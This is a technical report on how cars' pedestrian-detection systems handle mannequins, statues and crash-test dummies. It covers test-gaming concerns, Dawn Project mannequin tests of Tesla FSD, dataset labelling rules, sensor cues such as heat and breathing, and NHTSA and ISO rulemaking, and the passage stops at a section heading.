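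Nobody has produced evidence that Tesla's cars behaved differently in a test, but the clearance was limited. CarExpert noted that Euro NCAP had not been able to verify the contents of the code, and the innocent explanation seems to have come from Tesla. Having the same software in every production car doesn't rule out cheating either, because Volkswagen's emissions software was also in customers' cars and changed its behaviour only when it detected a test. A much better check is to buy an ordinary car and repeat the test somewhere unannounced, which CarExpert offered to help ANCAP do. In October 2022, Euro NCAP had not yet confirmed that it could replicate its official results.

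Test organisations have had similar doubts about physical parts. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP investigated ‘suspicious’ car parts marked ‘for crash test only’* reports that Euro NCAP confirmed finding airbags and seat foams with "unusual or suspicious labelling". Such labels suggest that someone knew the parts would be used in crash tests, but they do not prove that the parts differ from those in customers' cars.

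Euro NCAP's current rules make it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially prepared car. *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires test cars to be chosen at random from normal production and to have the latest software, and Euro NCAP publishes the version number. If inspectors suspect that a car contains prototype parts, Euro NCAP repeats the test. It then takes the manufacturer's next two models from dealers or the factory, no sooner than a month after the first customers receive theirs. These rules would not expose a production car whose software recognised the test track, because that car would have the correct software version.

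### Child-sized mannequins and a school bus

The Dawn Project, an American campaign group, has run the most widely seen tests outside the official programmes. Its founder, the software executive Dan O'Dowd, wants a ban on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD differs from the pedestrian AEB that rating programmes test.

In 2022 the group drove a Tesla Model 3 at a stationary child-sized figure on a Californian racetrack, and the car hit it repeatedly, WhichCar reported. An editor's note in IFLScience's *Video shows Tesla Autopilot repeatedly running over a child mannequin* says that Electrek investigated and claimed FSD was never engaged. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta testers prove FSD stops for children* described owners who ran their own tests to refute the result. Earlier that year Luminar, a lidar maker, had staged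 a similar demonstration in which a Tesla hit a child-sized mannequin and Luminar's car did not, according to The Drive's *Controversy erupts over video of FSD Tesla striking child mannequin*. Nearly everyone who has run such a test has had a stake in the result.

The 2025 tests used a more realistic scene. A school bus stood at the roadside with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, which legally required other traffic to stop, and someone pulled a child-sized mannequin across the road in front of the car. In February, The Dawn Project (2025) announced that version 13 of FSD drove past the bus and ran down the mannequin. In June, Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, reported on a new video in which a Model Y failed eight times in a row to stop in time. Reporters also watched a demonstration in Austin, Texas, shortly before Tesla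 started its robotaxi service there. According to NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch*, the car hit the mannequins in all six runs and drove on. Carscoops pointed out that FSD (Supervised) is meant for a "fully attentive driver", who should have braked.

Another objection is that the software may have correctly recognised the dummy as a dummy. A mannequin on a rope slides across the road with stiff legs, and a good enough detector might well distinguish it from a person. If so, the collisions would tell us little about how the car would respond to a child.

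The objection somewhat weakens the claim that FSD "will run down a child", but it does not excuse the car's behavior. Driving into a child-sized object in the lane is wrong whatever the object is, and passing the bus was illegal with or without a mannequin. The Model Y had also scored extremely well in Euro NCAP's tests, so its emergency braking responds to a foam figure that is not a person either. If Tesla's software brakes for that figure but classifies another child-sized dummy as unreal and doesn't brake, it treats the official figure as an exception, which is roughly how tuning to the test target would appear from outside.

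That inference would also be premature, because pedestrian AEB and FSD may use different software, the model's official score was almost three years old by June 2025, and the certified child dummy has swinging legs and measured proportions that a shop mannequin lacks. A tester could settle the question fairly cheaply by repeating the school-bus runs with both figures and recording how the car labels each one. The choice of figure would matter if the car stopped only for the certified dummy, but the objection would fail if the car hit both.

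### A fixed target or a varied one

A standard figure makes test results easier to interpret and compare. In early trials in Austria and Britain, Grover and colleagues found that cars performed differently with the same figure at two sites, probably because the backgrounds gave different contrast. If the figure had varied too, nobody could have worked out why. Williams, defending Euro NCAP's tests to CarExpert, said they must be precisely defined for results to be repeatable and comparisons fair. A manufacturer whose car fails also needs to reproduce the failure to fix it.

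Learning to brake for a test dummy may carry over to people, because much of the work, such as a wider camera view, faster brakes and better path prediction, helps with anyone who steps into the road. The crash studies modestly support this, since cars with systems developed alongside these tests hit fewer pedestrians. But Williams conceded that equivalent performance on the road "cannot be guaranteed", and only part of detector B's skill carries over.

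IIHS's original car-to-car braking test stopped distinguishing between vehicles. It ran at 12 and 25 mph with a passenger car as the target. By the end of 2022 every vehicle tested earned the top grade, and IIHS dropped the test. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* describes results from the replacement, which uses speeds of 31 to 43 mph and more than one kind of target. Ratings ranged from good to poor, with several well-known models at the bottom. The higher speeds may explain this spread as much as the new targets do.

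Euro NCAP's random draws and robustness layers make its tests somewhat more varied. Van Ratingen calls the approach a "domain definition", in which the programme may test anything within a published range. But the tests still hardly take the figure's appearance into account, so detectors A and B would score the same.

A test programme could vary the dummy and still keep its tests repeatable by having several bodies and outfits certified in advance, publishing them all, and letting the laboratory pick one at random. Manufacturers would then have to design for the whole set, which is harder to tune a system to than a single dummy. But someone would have to check every version against real people to certify it, and little of that work has been done even for the standard adult dummy.

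Keeping a figure secret would go further, much as machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data to test a system on examples it has not seen. A secret figure stops being useful once manufacturers have seen it, and it would be unfair to test one car with a harder figure than its rival. A programme could deal with both problems by using the same secret figure for every car in a given year, then publishing it and making another. Even then, a manufacturer whose car failed could argue that the new figure did not look human enough, and the programme would have no good reply without measurements of real people.

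From 2029, Euro NCAP plans to assess more of a car's assistance systems by sending test drivers on long journeys through ordinary traffic. Manufacturers will find it difficult to tune their systems for these drives, but the drives will rarely produce an emergency with a pedestrian, and the tester would have to intervene if one occurred. They are better suited to measuring how often a car brakes unnecessarily, including for statues and shop mannequins.

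## How training data label mannequins and statues

A detector's response to a statue depends partly on how annotators labelled statues in its training data. Engineers train detectors on camera images and lidar scans in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects and given each a class. An annotator can label a mannequin as a pedestrian, leave it unlabelled as part of the background, or mark it as an ignore region, where training neither rewards nor penalizes a detection.

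### What each rule teaches the detector

During training, the detector proposes boxes and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a pedestrian. The training program compares the score with the label, works out a penalty and adjusts the detector to make the penalty smaller. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the score that the detector gave to the correct answer. If a half-trained detector gives a mannequin a score of 0.9, the three rules have these effects:

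| Rule | Penalty | Effect on the score for similar figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | Rises slightly |
| Background | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | Falls sharply |
| Ignore region | None | No change |

The background penalty is about 22 times as large as the pedestrian penalty, so even a modest number of mannequins could affect training. Some training methods increase this effect with hard example mining, which concentrates training on the examples with the largest penalties.

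A detector trained with mannequins marked as ignore regions will probably still give them high pedestrian scores, because it has learned what pedestrians look like from thousands of people, and mannequins look much the same. It may therefore behave much like a detector trained with mannequins labeled as pedestrians.

Ignore regions generally improve detectors. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) stopped their training program from using these regions as examples of background, and the miss rate on an American benchmark fell from 12.7 to 11.4%. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) removed the same safeguard, and their detector's miss rate rose from 9.4 to 10.9%. Both teams averaged the miss rate over settings from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. But ignore regions also cover crowds and doubtful shapes, so these gains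 are weak evidence about mannequins in particular.

### The written rules

Outsiders seldom see carmakers' labelling rules, so public research datasets are the best available guide. They disagree with each other.

Zhang and colleagues gave the clearest instruction for CityPersons, a set of 5,000 street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. They told annotators to search each image for "fake humans", including statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and mark them as ignore regions. The labelling tool used outlines from an earlier project to show annotators the real people one at a time, but they had to find the fake ones themselves. This made fake humans easier to overlook than real people, and any statue the annotators missed became background by default.

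The Waymo Open Dataset treats mannequins as background. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reproduces the list of exclusions from Waymo's label specification, which includes mannequins, statues, dummies, posters, reflections and people indoors. "Dummies" seems to cover the foam figures on test tracks, so a carmaker using this rule would have to make an exception for them. The rule also leaves both a shopper behind a window and the mannequin next to them unlabelled.

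EuroCity Persons contains over 47,300 images from 31 European cities. Braun and colleagues put reflections and depictions, such as large posters, in a separate class. Their description of that class doesn't mention mannequins or statues. An annotator could reasonably have labeled a statue as a depiction, marked it as an ignore region because they were unsure, or left it unlabeled.

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) calls nuScenes one of the most widely used datasets for autonomous driving, but the dataset's rule for labeling mannequins is unconfirmed. *nuScenes* (2020) announced the publication of its annotator instructions, and its supplement counts the label "adult" as a pedestrian. An annotation guide from 2020 that circulates online classes mannequins as adult pedestrians. According to *Thinking Like an Annotator* (2023), nuImages, a related set of camera images,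 also has a class named "adult pedestrian". The shared name suggests that the guide is connected to these datasets, but its origin is unclear, so it can't confirm the nuScenes rule.

*Mixed Signals* (2025), a lidar dataset, includes the full specification given to its annotators. The specification defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot and excludes reflections, but it does not mention mannequins or statues, and its table of edge cases is empty. One instruction for unclear objects is "Do not label", while another is to use an "unsure" category that is missing from the list of classes. Even with a clear rule, an annotator might have been unable to tell a mannequin from a person standing still, because the data contain no camera images.

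Outside driving, Open Images, a general image collection with boxes for 600 object categories, has a separate mark for boxed objects that are depictions, such as drawings. Annotators therefore don't have to decide whether a depiction counts as the object, a question on which people differ. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that people's backgrounds and experiences, and ambiguity in the depictions, influence how they label images.

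#### Do annotators follow the rules?

Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's labels often broke Waymo's own rules, so they had to prepare 101 images by hand to get a reliable test set. Their example of a violation involves small items that a pedestrian carries, so it does not show how often annotators labelled mannequins by mistake. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) identified 85 boxes in KITTI, an older driving dataset, that were labelled as pedestrians but did not contain one.

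Software can do some of this work, but it may struggle with long instructions. Vats and colleagues asked several systems to mark pedestrians, giving them either a single word or the full guidelines. With the full guidelines, the precision of one system, GroundedSAM, fell from 88 to 29%, while that of Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from Google, rose from 79 to 81%. The researchers' own system, in which one component marks the pedestrians and another checks the result against the rules, reached 91%. These figures cover all kinds of error, including badly drawn outlines, and do not count mannequin errors separately.

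### One output, three scores

The labelling rule also affects how good a detector appears. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that it finds. Suppose a street contains 10 people and 2 mannequins. Detector C finds 9 of the people and marks both mannequins as pedestrians. Detector D finds the same 9 people but marks neither mannequin.

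| Rule for mannequins | C: precision | C: recall | D: precision | D: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 11/11 = 100% | 11/12 = 91.7% | 9/9 = 100% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Background | 9/11 = 81.8% | 9/10 = 90% | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Ignore region | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% |

C's output is the same in every row, but it gets three different scores because the rule for mannequins changes. C scores higher than D if mannequins count as pedestrians, D scores higher if they count as background, and the two tie if the scoring program ignores them. D is better at telling people from mannequins, but under the pedestrian rule this lowers its recall by almost 17 points.

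A similar choice arises outside benchmarks. *Zeus* (2020) describes a car that won a collegiate self-driving contest in which the first "pedestrian" on the course was a child-sized dummy. The team treated detecting the dummy as a success, but under Waymo's rule it would be a false positive.

Braun and colleagues counted detections of posters and reflections as errors because of the intended use in cars. Other researchers can easily ignore these objects in scoring instead, since they have their own class. Users of CityPersons have less choice, because the published totals don't separate ignore regions containing statues from other ignore regions.

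### Reasons for each rule

Labelling mannequins as pedestrians is mainly a precaution. A detector that has learned to reject stiff, motionless figures may also reject a person waiting at the kerb, which is much worse than mistaking a mannequin for a person. The rule also reduces the harm from annotators' mistakes. Taking a mannequin for a person adds one odd example to the pedestrian class, whereas if annotators take a person for a mannequin and leave them as background, training penalises the detector for finding a human being.

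The pedestrian rule is also easier to apply consistently, because annotators need to judge only whether something has a human shape. Deciding whether it is human can be much harder. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, measured this difficulty using the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell" to the question of whether an object is a human being. If at least one annotator gives a definite answer, the ambiguity is

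α = 1 − (1 − u/n) × 2 × |y/(n − u) − 1/2|

where n is the number of answers, y the number of "yes" answers and u the number of "can't tell" answers. The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the definite answers split evenly. It is also 1 if nobody can tell.

Suppose ten annotators are asked whether a distant figure outside a clothes shop is a person. Six say yes, three say no and one can't tell. The figure's ambiguity score is 1 − 0.9 × 2 × (6/9 − 1/2), or 0.70. Schwirten and colleagues removed objects scoring 0.65 or more from the EuroCity training data. They used a model to predict the annotators' answers because the published labels do not record disagreement. The retrained detector made fewer false detections and missed only slightly more people, although it did worse on people who were largely hidden.

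Removing ambiguous objects would have excluded the figure outside the clothes shop but kept a mannequin in plain view, because everyone would answer no and its ambiguity would be 0. A dataset filtered this way therefore still needs a rule for mannequins. Schwirten and colleagues advise keeping such rules short, since annotators can't remember everything in a long guide.

The argument for the background rule is that the "pedestrian" class should contain only real people. This matters most when developers use the same labels to train software that predicts movement. Suppose the data contain 100 people standing at a kerb, and 20 of them step into the road within a few seconds. The software would learn that a standing pedestrian has a 20% chance of stepping out. Adding 25 mannequins to the class would lower that to 20 in 125, or 16%. The software would then underestimate the chance that a real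 person steps out and overestimate it for a mannequin. Mannequins are probably much rarer than this in real data, so the distortion may be small, but a dataset collected in shopping streets could contain a noticeable number of them.

Ignore regions avoid both kinds of harm during training, but they discard information. A separate class for human-shaped objects seems better because developers can later convert it to any of the three rules, whereas they can't identify the statues among ignore regions with no recorded reason. A separate class may also improve detection. When Braun and colleagues counted cyclists and other riders detected as pedestrians as errors, adding a rider class lowered the pedestrian miss rate from 11.0% to 10.3%. However, their dataset had nearly 20,000 riders, and few street datasets are likely to contain close to that many mannequins.

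Annotators would still need a way to record doubt. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel ImageNet, a general image collection. Its annotators could press a "Not sure" button and list the classes they were considering. In a driving dataset, recording "person or mannequin" would be more useful than leaving the region blank.

### Merging datasets with opposite rules

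Developers combine datasets to get more variety, and conflicting rules can come along with the images. Suppose a merged collection contains 400 similar mannequins, 300 labelled as pedestrians and 100 left as background. If the detector gives them all the score p, the average penalty is

−0.75 ln p − 0.25 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.75. The detector would learn to be 75% confident that such a mannequin is a pedestrian, simply because one dataset contributed three times as many of them as the other. Mannequins in ignore regions add no penalty, so merging them with either of the other kinds creates no direct conflict.

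The calculation assumes that the detector can't distinguish the datasets, but it may be able to. Braun and colleagues note that images from KITTI and EuroCity Persons visibly differ in colour and style. A detector could learn to classify mannequins as pedestrians in images from one camera and as background in images from the other. It would do well on both datasets' tests, but its response to mannequins in images from a third camera, such as the one in a production car, would be hard to predict.

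No experiment here merged opposite mannequin rules, but Braun and colleagues deliberately damaged their training labels in ways that resemble such a conflict:

| Change to the training labels | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Boxes added at random places, 20% as many as the real ones | 9.4% |
| Boxes added around an early detector's false positives, 10% as many | 12.7% |
| A quarter of the boxes deleted | 11.7% |

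Random labelling errors did no measurable harm, but labelling objects that a detector already classified as pedestrians was very harmful. Mannequins belong to the second group, but the comparison exaggerates their likely effect because the researchers added about 11,000 boxes containing mistakes of every sort.

The deletions left real people in the images as unlabelled background. Training on three quarters of the data with its labels intact gave a miss rate of 10.0%, so losing examples explains only about a quarter of the increase in misses. The rest probably came from teaching the detector that some people were background. With another detector, the same deletions raised the miss rate by 3.0 points with hard example mining and 1.7 points without it, as one would expect if the mining repeatedly selected the unlabelled people for training.

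Developers can also train a detector on one dataset and then on another. A detector that Braun and colleagues trained only on EuroCity Persons had a miss rate of 22.5% on the CityPersons validation images. Further training on CityPersons cut this to 14.9%, lower than the 17.2% from training on CityPersons alone. The detector evidently adapted to the second dataset's conventions, including the shape of its boxes. It would probably also follow the second dataset's rule for mannequins, unless that rule was to ignore them during training, in which case it might still treat them as it learned to from the first dataset.

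A more careful merger would keep track of what each dataset's annotators looked for. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2023) addresses a related problem, in which annotators have labelled only some of the classes in an image. Its training program uses a model's predictions to decide which unlabelled classes are probably absent from the image, and leaves the uncertain ones out of the penalty. This gave an average precision of 16.7, compared with 17.0 when it was given the true list of absent classes.

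The same idea could work for a class of human-shaped objects. The program would include the class in the penalty only where annotators had labelled it. But this wouldn't correct the labels of mannequins that annotators had already marked as pedestrians. Somebody would have to find and relabel those.

### Measured errors on mannequins and statues

Apparently, no one has published how often pedestrian detectors mistake mannequins or statues for people. The closest evidence concerns posters and reflections. As Braun and colleagues raised their detector's confidence threshold, these made up a growing share of the remaining false detections because other mistakes disappeared first. Statues might cause similarly persistent errors in camera images, but this is a guess, and the detector dates from 2018.

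*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 402 false detections by hand into eleven types. This kind of tally helps developers decide what to fix, but it gives each type's share of the errors rather than an error rate. To calculate how often a detector mislabels mannequins as pedestrians, researchers must also count the mannequins it correctly ignored.

Such a count could use the 8,399 ignore regions in the training and validation parts of CityPersons. A few people could go through them and note which contain mannequins or statues. If they found 200, and a detector labelled half of them as pedestrians, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The researchers should train the same detector under each of the three rules and test it on figures left out of training. Otherwise, a difference between two detectors might reflect only their annotators' instructions.

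## Which signals separate a person from a figure

A detector can learn from labels to tell people from mannequins only if its sensors record some difference between them. A mannequin has a human shape, but it doesn't walk, sway, breathe or produce heat, and its skin contains no water. A car could use any of these differences, although each becomes unreliable in some ordinary situation.

A person who is standing still is hard to tell apart from a figure. For example, a man might be waiting at the kerb on a winter night in a thick coat, with his hood up and his hands in his pockets. He isn't walking, almost none of his skin is showing, and the outside of his coat is nearly as cold as the air. If a heated, articulated foam test target crossed the road in front of him, with its legs swinging and its face warm, a system that looks for movement and heat would detect stronger signs of life in the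 target than in the man.

### Shape and pose

Size can distinguish a larger-than-life statue from a person if the car has lidar. To a single camera, a 2.7-metre statue 30 metres away looks as tall as a 1.8-metre person 20 metres away. With the distance from lidar, the software can calculate that the statue is far taller than almost any person.

Shape is much less useful for life-size figures, because their makers copied human proportions. The remaining differences are small. If a camera spreads a 50-degree view over 1,920 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.8 cm at 40 metres, so a hand is four or five pixels wide and the narrow joint at a mannequin's wrist is invisible. The joint might show at 5 metres, but a car at 50 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop under full braking.

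Requiring a closer match to the human outline would make a detector reject more people. The man's coat hides the gap between his legs, and in the Canadian trials, adding an umbrella made every car tested with it hit the figure more often.

### Movement and stillness

Walking is strong evidence that a figure is a person. Cameras and lidar can track the change in position, and radar can detect the micro-Doppler pattern of the swinging legs. A step takes about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres, so there is often time to observe one. However, articulated test dummies are designed to imitate the micro-Doppler pattern, and real pedestrians often stand still.

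Cars already brake for figures that don't move. NHTSA tested six cars from model year 2023 in near-total darkness and counted how many met the requirements of the American standard:

| What the mannequin did | High beams | Low beams |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Stood still in the lane | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Walked along the lane | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The table shows that these systems can respond to a mannequin that isn't moving. It can't establish whether stillness made the mannequin harder to detect, because the scenarios differ in more than movement and the table covers only six cars.

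Aptiv, a supplier of car electronics, told NHTSA during the rulemaking that people standing beside a road always make small movements, and suggested giving the stationary mannequin some upper-body motion. NHTSA declined because there was no agreed standard for such movements and it had no experience testing with them.

Small movements are hard to measure from a car. At 40 metres, a sway of 1 cm is less than one pixel for the camera described above. Radar could do better, but it must observe for longer to separate smaller differences in speed. The smallest difference it can separate is λ/(2T), where λ is the wavelength and T is the observation time. At 77 GHz, an observation of 20 milliseconds separates speeds about 10 cm/s apart. If a person sways at 1 cm/s, the radar needs about a fifth of a second, and in that time a bump in the road or a touch of the brakes can change the car's own speed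 by more than 1 cm/s.

### Breathing

Radar can also measure breathing, because the rising chest slightly shortens the path of the radio waves and shifts the phase of the returning wave. *Investigation of mmWave Radar Technology For Non-contact Vital Sign Monitoring* (2023) compared low-power radars at 24, 60 and 120 GHz. All three detected breathing and heartbeat in people, and the 120 GHz radar did best. At 60 cm, the noise was equivalent to a movement of 0.04 mm for the 24 GHz radar and 0.01 mm for the other two. Car radars operate at 77 GHz, which is within this range, so their frequency does not prevent them from measuring breathing.

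Breathing is harder to measure by radar when a person is standing. Helal, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Radar-based Respiratory Rate Monitoring in Standing Position*, found that the small movements people make to keep their balance can be mistaken for breathing. Their best method still came within about 1.5 breaths a minute of the rate measured by a chest belt. The balancing movements would also help a car tell a person from a statue, because a statue doesn't make them.

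These methods come from health care, where the person is close to the radar and the radar stays in place. *Vital Signs Monitoring with mmWave OFDM JCAS System* (2025) describes trials at 1 to 4 metres with a 26.5 GHz radar, in which people sat, stood, walked, held their breath or stood behind an obstacle. A moving car has two further problems:

- **Time.** At 15 breaths a minute, one breath takes four seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in that time, so it would have to start measuring long before it needed to brake.
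- **Its own speed.** If the chest moves 5 mm in two seconds, it shifts a 77 GHz signal by about 1.3 Hz. The car's approach shifts the same signal by about 7,100 Hz, and an error of just 1 cm/s in the car's estimate of its speed amounts to 5 Hz. The software could cancel part of this by comparing the chest with a lamp post nearby, but not the vibration of the radar itself.

Detecting breathing might therefore help a car waiting at a crossing, but would hardly help one approaching at speed. Radio waves pass through most dry clothing, so the man's coat would hide his breathing much less than it hides his warmth.

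### Heat

A thermal camera detects wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, and skin at 32 °C radiates most strongly at about 9.5 micrometres. The camera does not need headlights. *Examination of Pedestrian Detection Systems* (Linder, 2020) reports that it can see up to four times as far as typical headlights reach.

Linder's report describes track tests that the research company VSI Labs ran for FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras. VSI fitted a Ford Fusion with a thermal camera, an ordinary camera and radar, and drove it at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a heated target. The tests covered daylight, darkness and low sun, with five runs in each of five set-ups. The Ford succeeded in every run, although in two it touched the target without knocking it over. Four production cars from model year 2019, none of which used thermal cameras for braking, hit the target in all but two of the night-time cases.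 In the low-sun tests, the Ford went first, when the sun was lowest, so the order did not favour it.

The daytime count looks wrong. Linder reports 42 passes in 50 runs for the four production cars, but each car had two daytime set-ups with at most five runs in each, so together they could have made at most 40 runs. The total probably includes the Ford's ten runs.

A second round of tests followed in September 2024, using the scenarios of the American standard and a heated adult mannequin. The company, now called Teledyne FLIR, described the mannequin as representative of a human's thermal signature. According to its *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, only the car with the thermal camera passed every night test.

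These results are good evidence that a thermal camera can help a car detect a warm figure in the dark, but much weaker evidence that heat separates people from figures, because both rounds used a heated target. To test that, VSI would have had to repeat the runs with the heating off and see whether the car's label changed. Linder suggested that heat could reduce false activations, but the first tests for those were still unfinished in 2020. A research car can also brake more readily than a production car because it has no customers who would be bothered by unnecessary braking.

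Several ordinary things can defeat a thermal camera:

- **Clothing.** The waiting man's face may be the only warm part of him on view. If a thermal camera has 640 pixels across a 50-degree view, a face 15 cm wide covers fewer than three of them at 40 metres.
- **Warm surroundings.** The American standard allows tests in air between 0 and 40 °C. Near 32 °C, a person may be about as warm as the wall behind them.
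- **Sunshine.** A bronze statue that has stood in the sun all afternoon can be warmer than skin.
- **Glass.** Window glass blocks radiation at these wavelengths. The camera records the temperature of the window, so it can't tell a mannequin in a shop from the assistant dressing it.

### Water in the skin

Test targets match skin at typical lidar wavelengths, around 0.9 micrometres. At about 1.45 micrometres, in the short-wave infrared, the water in living skin absorbs light strongly, so skin looks dark whatever its visible colour. Dry plastic, plaster and painted foam can stay bright at that wavelength.

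A sensor could measure the same spot at two wavelengths and compare the results. If a patch of skin reflected 50% at the shorter wavelength and 10% at the longer one, the ratio would be 5 to 1, while a painted surface that reflected 50% at both would give 1 to 1. The ratio is mostly unaffected by distance and lighting, because they change both measurements in about the same proportion.

The signal only works on bare skin. Gloves, a scarf and a hood block most of it, and a film of rain on a statue absorbs the same wavelengths as the water in skin. The face appears as small as it does to a thermal camera, so the method probably needs a high-resolution sensor or a short distance. A test dummy that matches skin at lidar wavelengths may not match it at 1.45 micrometres, so a system that relied on this ratio might reject the official dummy.

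### Setting

Software can also use a figure's location. A figure standing on a stone block a metre above the pavement is probably a statue, and a map can record monuments in advance. The map works at any distance and in any weather, however lifelike the statue is.

A map of known statues is an unreliable signal because people stand next to statues and children climb on them. If the car's position is uncertain by 3 metres, it could match any figure within an area of about 28 square metres to a single mapped statue, including a tourist posing beside it. The map also goes out of date when somebody moves a statue, and it doesn't help with a mannequin that a shopkeeper puts out each morning. Shop fronts are particularly ambiguous because both mannequins and people are often found there.

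### Combining the signals

No single signal settles the question, so software has to weigh several. Bayes' rule describes how. It starts with the odds that a figure is a person and updates them for each observation:

new odds = old odds × (share of people who show the sign ÷ share of figures that show it)

The following percentages are invented, for upright figures beside an ordinary street:

| Observation | People | Human-shaped objects | Effect on the odds |
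|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 5% | 99% | Divided by about 20 |
| Moving | 95% | 1% | Multiplied by 95 |
| No heat detected | 2% | 98% | Divided by about 50 |
| Heat detected | 98% | 2% | Multiplied by about 50 |

Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 that an upright shape is a person, since people are far more common than statues. The shape is standing still, which reduces the odds to 5 to 1. The thermal camera detects no heat, which reduces them to 1 to 10. The probability that it is a person is now 1 in 11, or about 9%.

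The waiting man would get this score, but the heated target walking past him would be rated human at odds of nearly half a million to one.

The calculation treats the two effects as independent, but they may not be. People who stand still outdoors in winter tend to wrap up warmly. Suppose 20% of motionless people show no detectable heat, compared with 2% of people in general. The lack of heat then divides the odds that the man is a person by only about 5, which brings them to 1 to 1, or 50%. Software that ignored this link would greatly overestimate the probability that he was a mannequin.

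The starting odds matter just as much. If half of the upright figures outside a shop are mannequins, the odds that one of them is a person start at 1 to 1, and the original calculation ends at 1 to 1,000. The vehicle would then give a customer waiting motionless by the door only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a person.

The software also has to distinguish a figure with no body heat from one whose heat the camera can't measure. An air-temperature reading from a mannequin in the open is evidence that it isn't alive. If a figure is behind glass, or too far away for the camera to resolve its face, the lack of visible heat isn't evidence either way and shouldn't change the odds. Even a correct estimate of 9% isn't enough to decide whether the car should brake, because the threshold for braking depends on the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

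### The cold mannequin in the American test

The American test does not require its stationary mannequin to be warm, so the mannequin can show both signs in the example, stillness and a lack of heat. A system that brakes for pedestrians only when it detects body heat could ignore this mannequin and fail. A system that treats heat as one piece of evidence would have less trouble with a crossing mannequin. With the invented numbers, the mannequin's movement would outweigh its coldness and leave odds of nearly 200 to 1 in favour of a person.

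A manufacturer can avoid the conflict by treating heat as evidence of a person without treating its absence as evidence against one. The car would then pass the test with a cold mannequin and find more people at night, but would still treat cold statues as pedestrians. Under the present test, manufacturers therefore have reason to use thermal cameras to prevent missed detections but to avoid using them to tell figures from people.

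When NHTSA drafted the standard, it asked whether the mannequins should have thermal characteristics. Five organisations commented on the idea: the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, AAA, and three companies with a commercial interest as makers of thermal cameras, Adasky, Owl AI and Teledyne. Owl AI and Teledyne explained that thermal imaging captures the radiation that pedestrians emit and so distinguishes them easily from other objects. AAA, which had no such commercial interest, also supported thermal specifications, especially for night tests.

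NHTSA did not include heated mannequins in its 2024 final rule, saying it lacked "the body of research necessary" to develop test protocols with them. It agreed that they might be a topic for future consideration and said it would monitor their development.

That answer was reasonable for a legal requirement, which has to produce the same result in every laboratory. The requirement would have to specify how warm each part of the figure should be, in what clothes and at what air temperature. But the answer leaves regulators, standards bodies and carmakers waiting for one another. NHTSA wants research and established standards before it adds a property to the mannequin, ISO's standard focuses on sensors already in common use, and carmakers have less reason to fit a thermal camera when the official mannequin gives off no heat for it to detect.

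The summary of NHTSA's November 2024 amendments does not mention heat. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In the agency's preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on unnecessary braking. Carmakers could respond by reporting how often their systems brake for human-shaped objects, although NHTSA does not specifically ask for this in the announcement.

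### Heated targets today

4activeSystems' heated range includes static and articulated adult and child dummies, as well as cyclists, a roe deer and a larger deer, according to its *4activeHT* product page. The *4activeHT* data sheet (2024) describes a cover with electric heating mats and a control unit for five zones: the head, torso, legs, hands and arms.

The separate heating zones could make the target much more useful than a uniformly warm one. A laboratory could imitate someone in a thick coat by heating only the head, then test the same figure fully heated and unheated. A car that stopped only for the fully heated figure would be relying on more warmth than many people show in winter.

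For now, engineers use heated targets mainly in development. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* explains that the targets help them find the limits of their sensors in poor light. It also mentions "potential ISO revisions that may incorporate thermal requirements". This is a prediction from a company that sells heated targets, and ISO has not announced such a requirement.

ISO reviewed its 2018 standard for pedestrian targets in 2024 and confirmed it, so heating the targets remains optional. That October, ISO registered a revision whose published scope covers sensors in common use and, "where possible, anticipated future sensing technologies". This wording could include thermal cameras, but it also appears in the 2018 edition.

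## How a car should respond to a human-shaped object

Suppose a car's software correctly estimates that a motionless shape ahead has a 9% chance of being a person. Engineers still have to choose how the car should respond, and there are three main policies. Under a pedestrian policy, the car treats every human-shaped object as a pedestrian. Under an obstacle policy, it treats anything it has recognised as an inanimate figure much as it would a bin or a bollard. Under a risk policy, it never assigns a label, and its response depends on the probability that the object is a person, the object's position and the damage a collision would do.

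### The case for each policy

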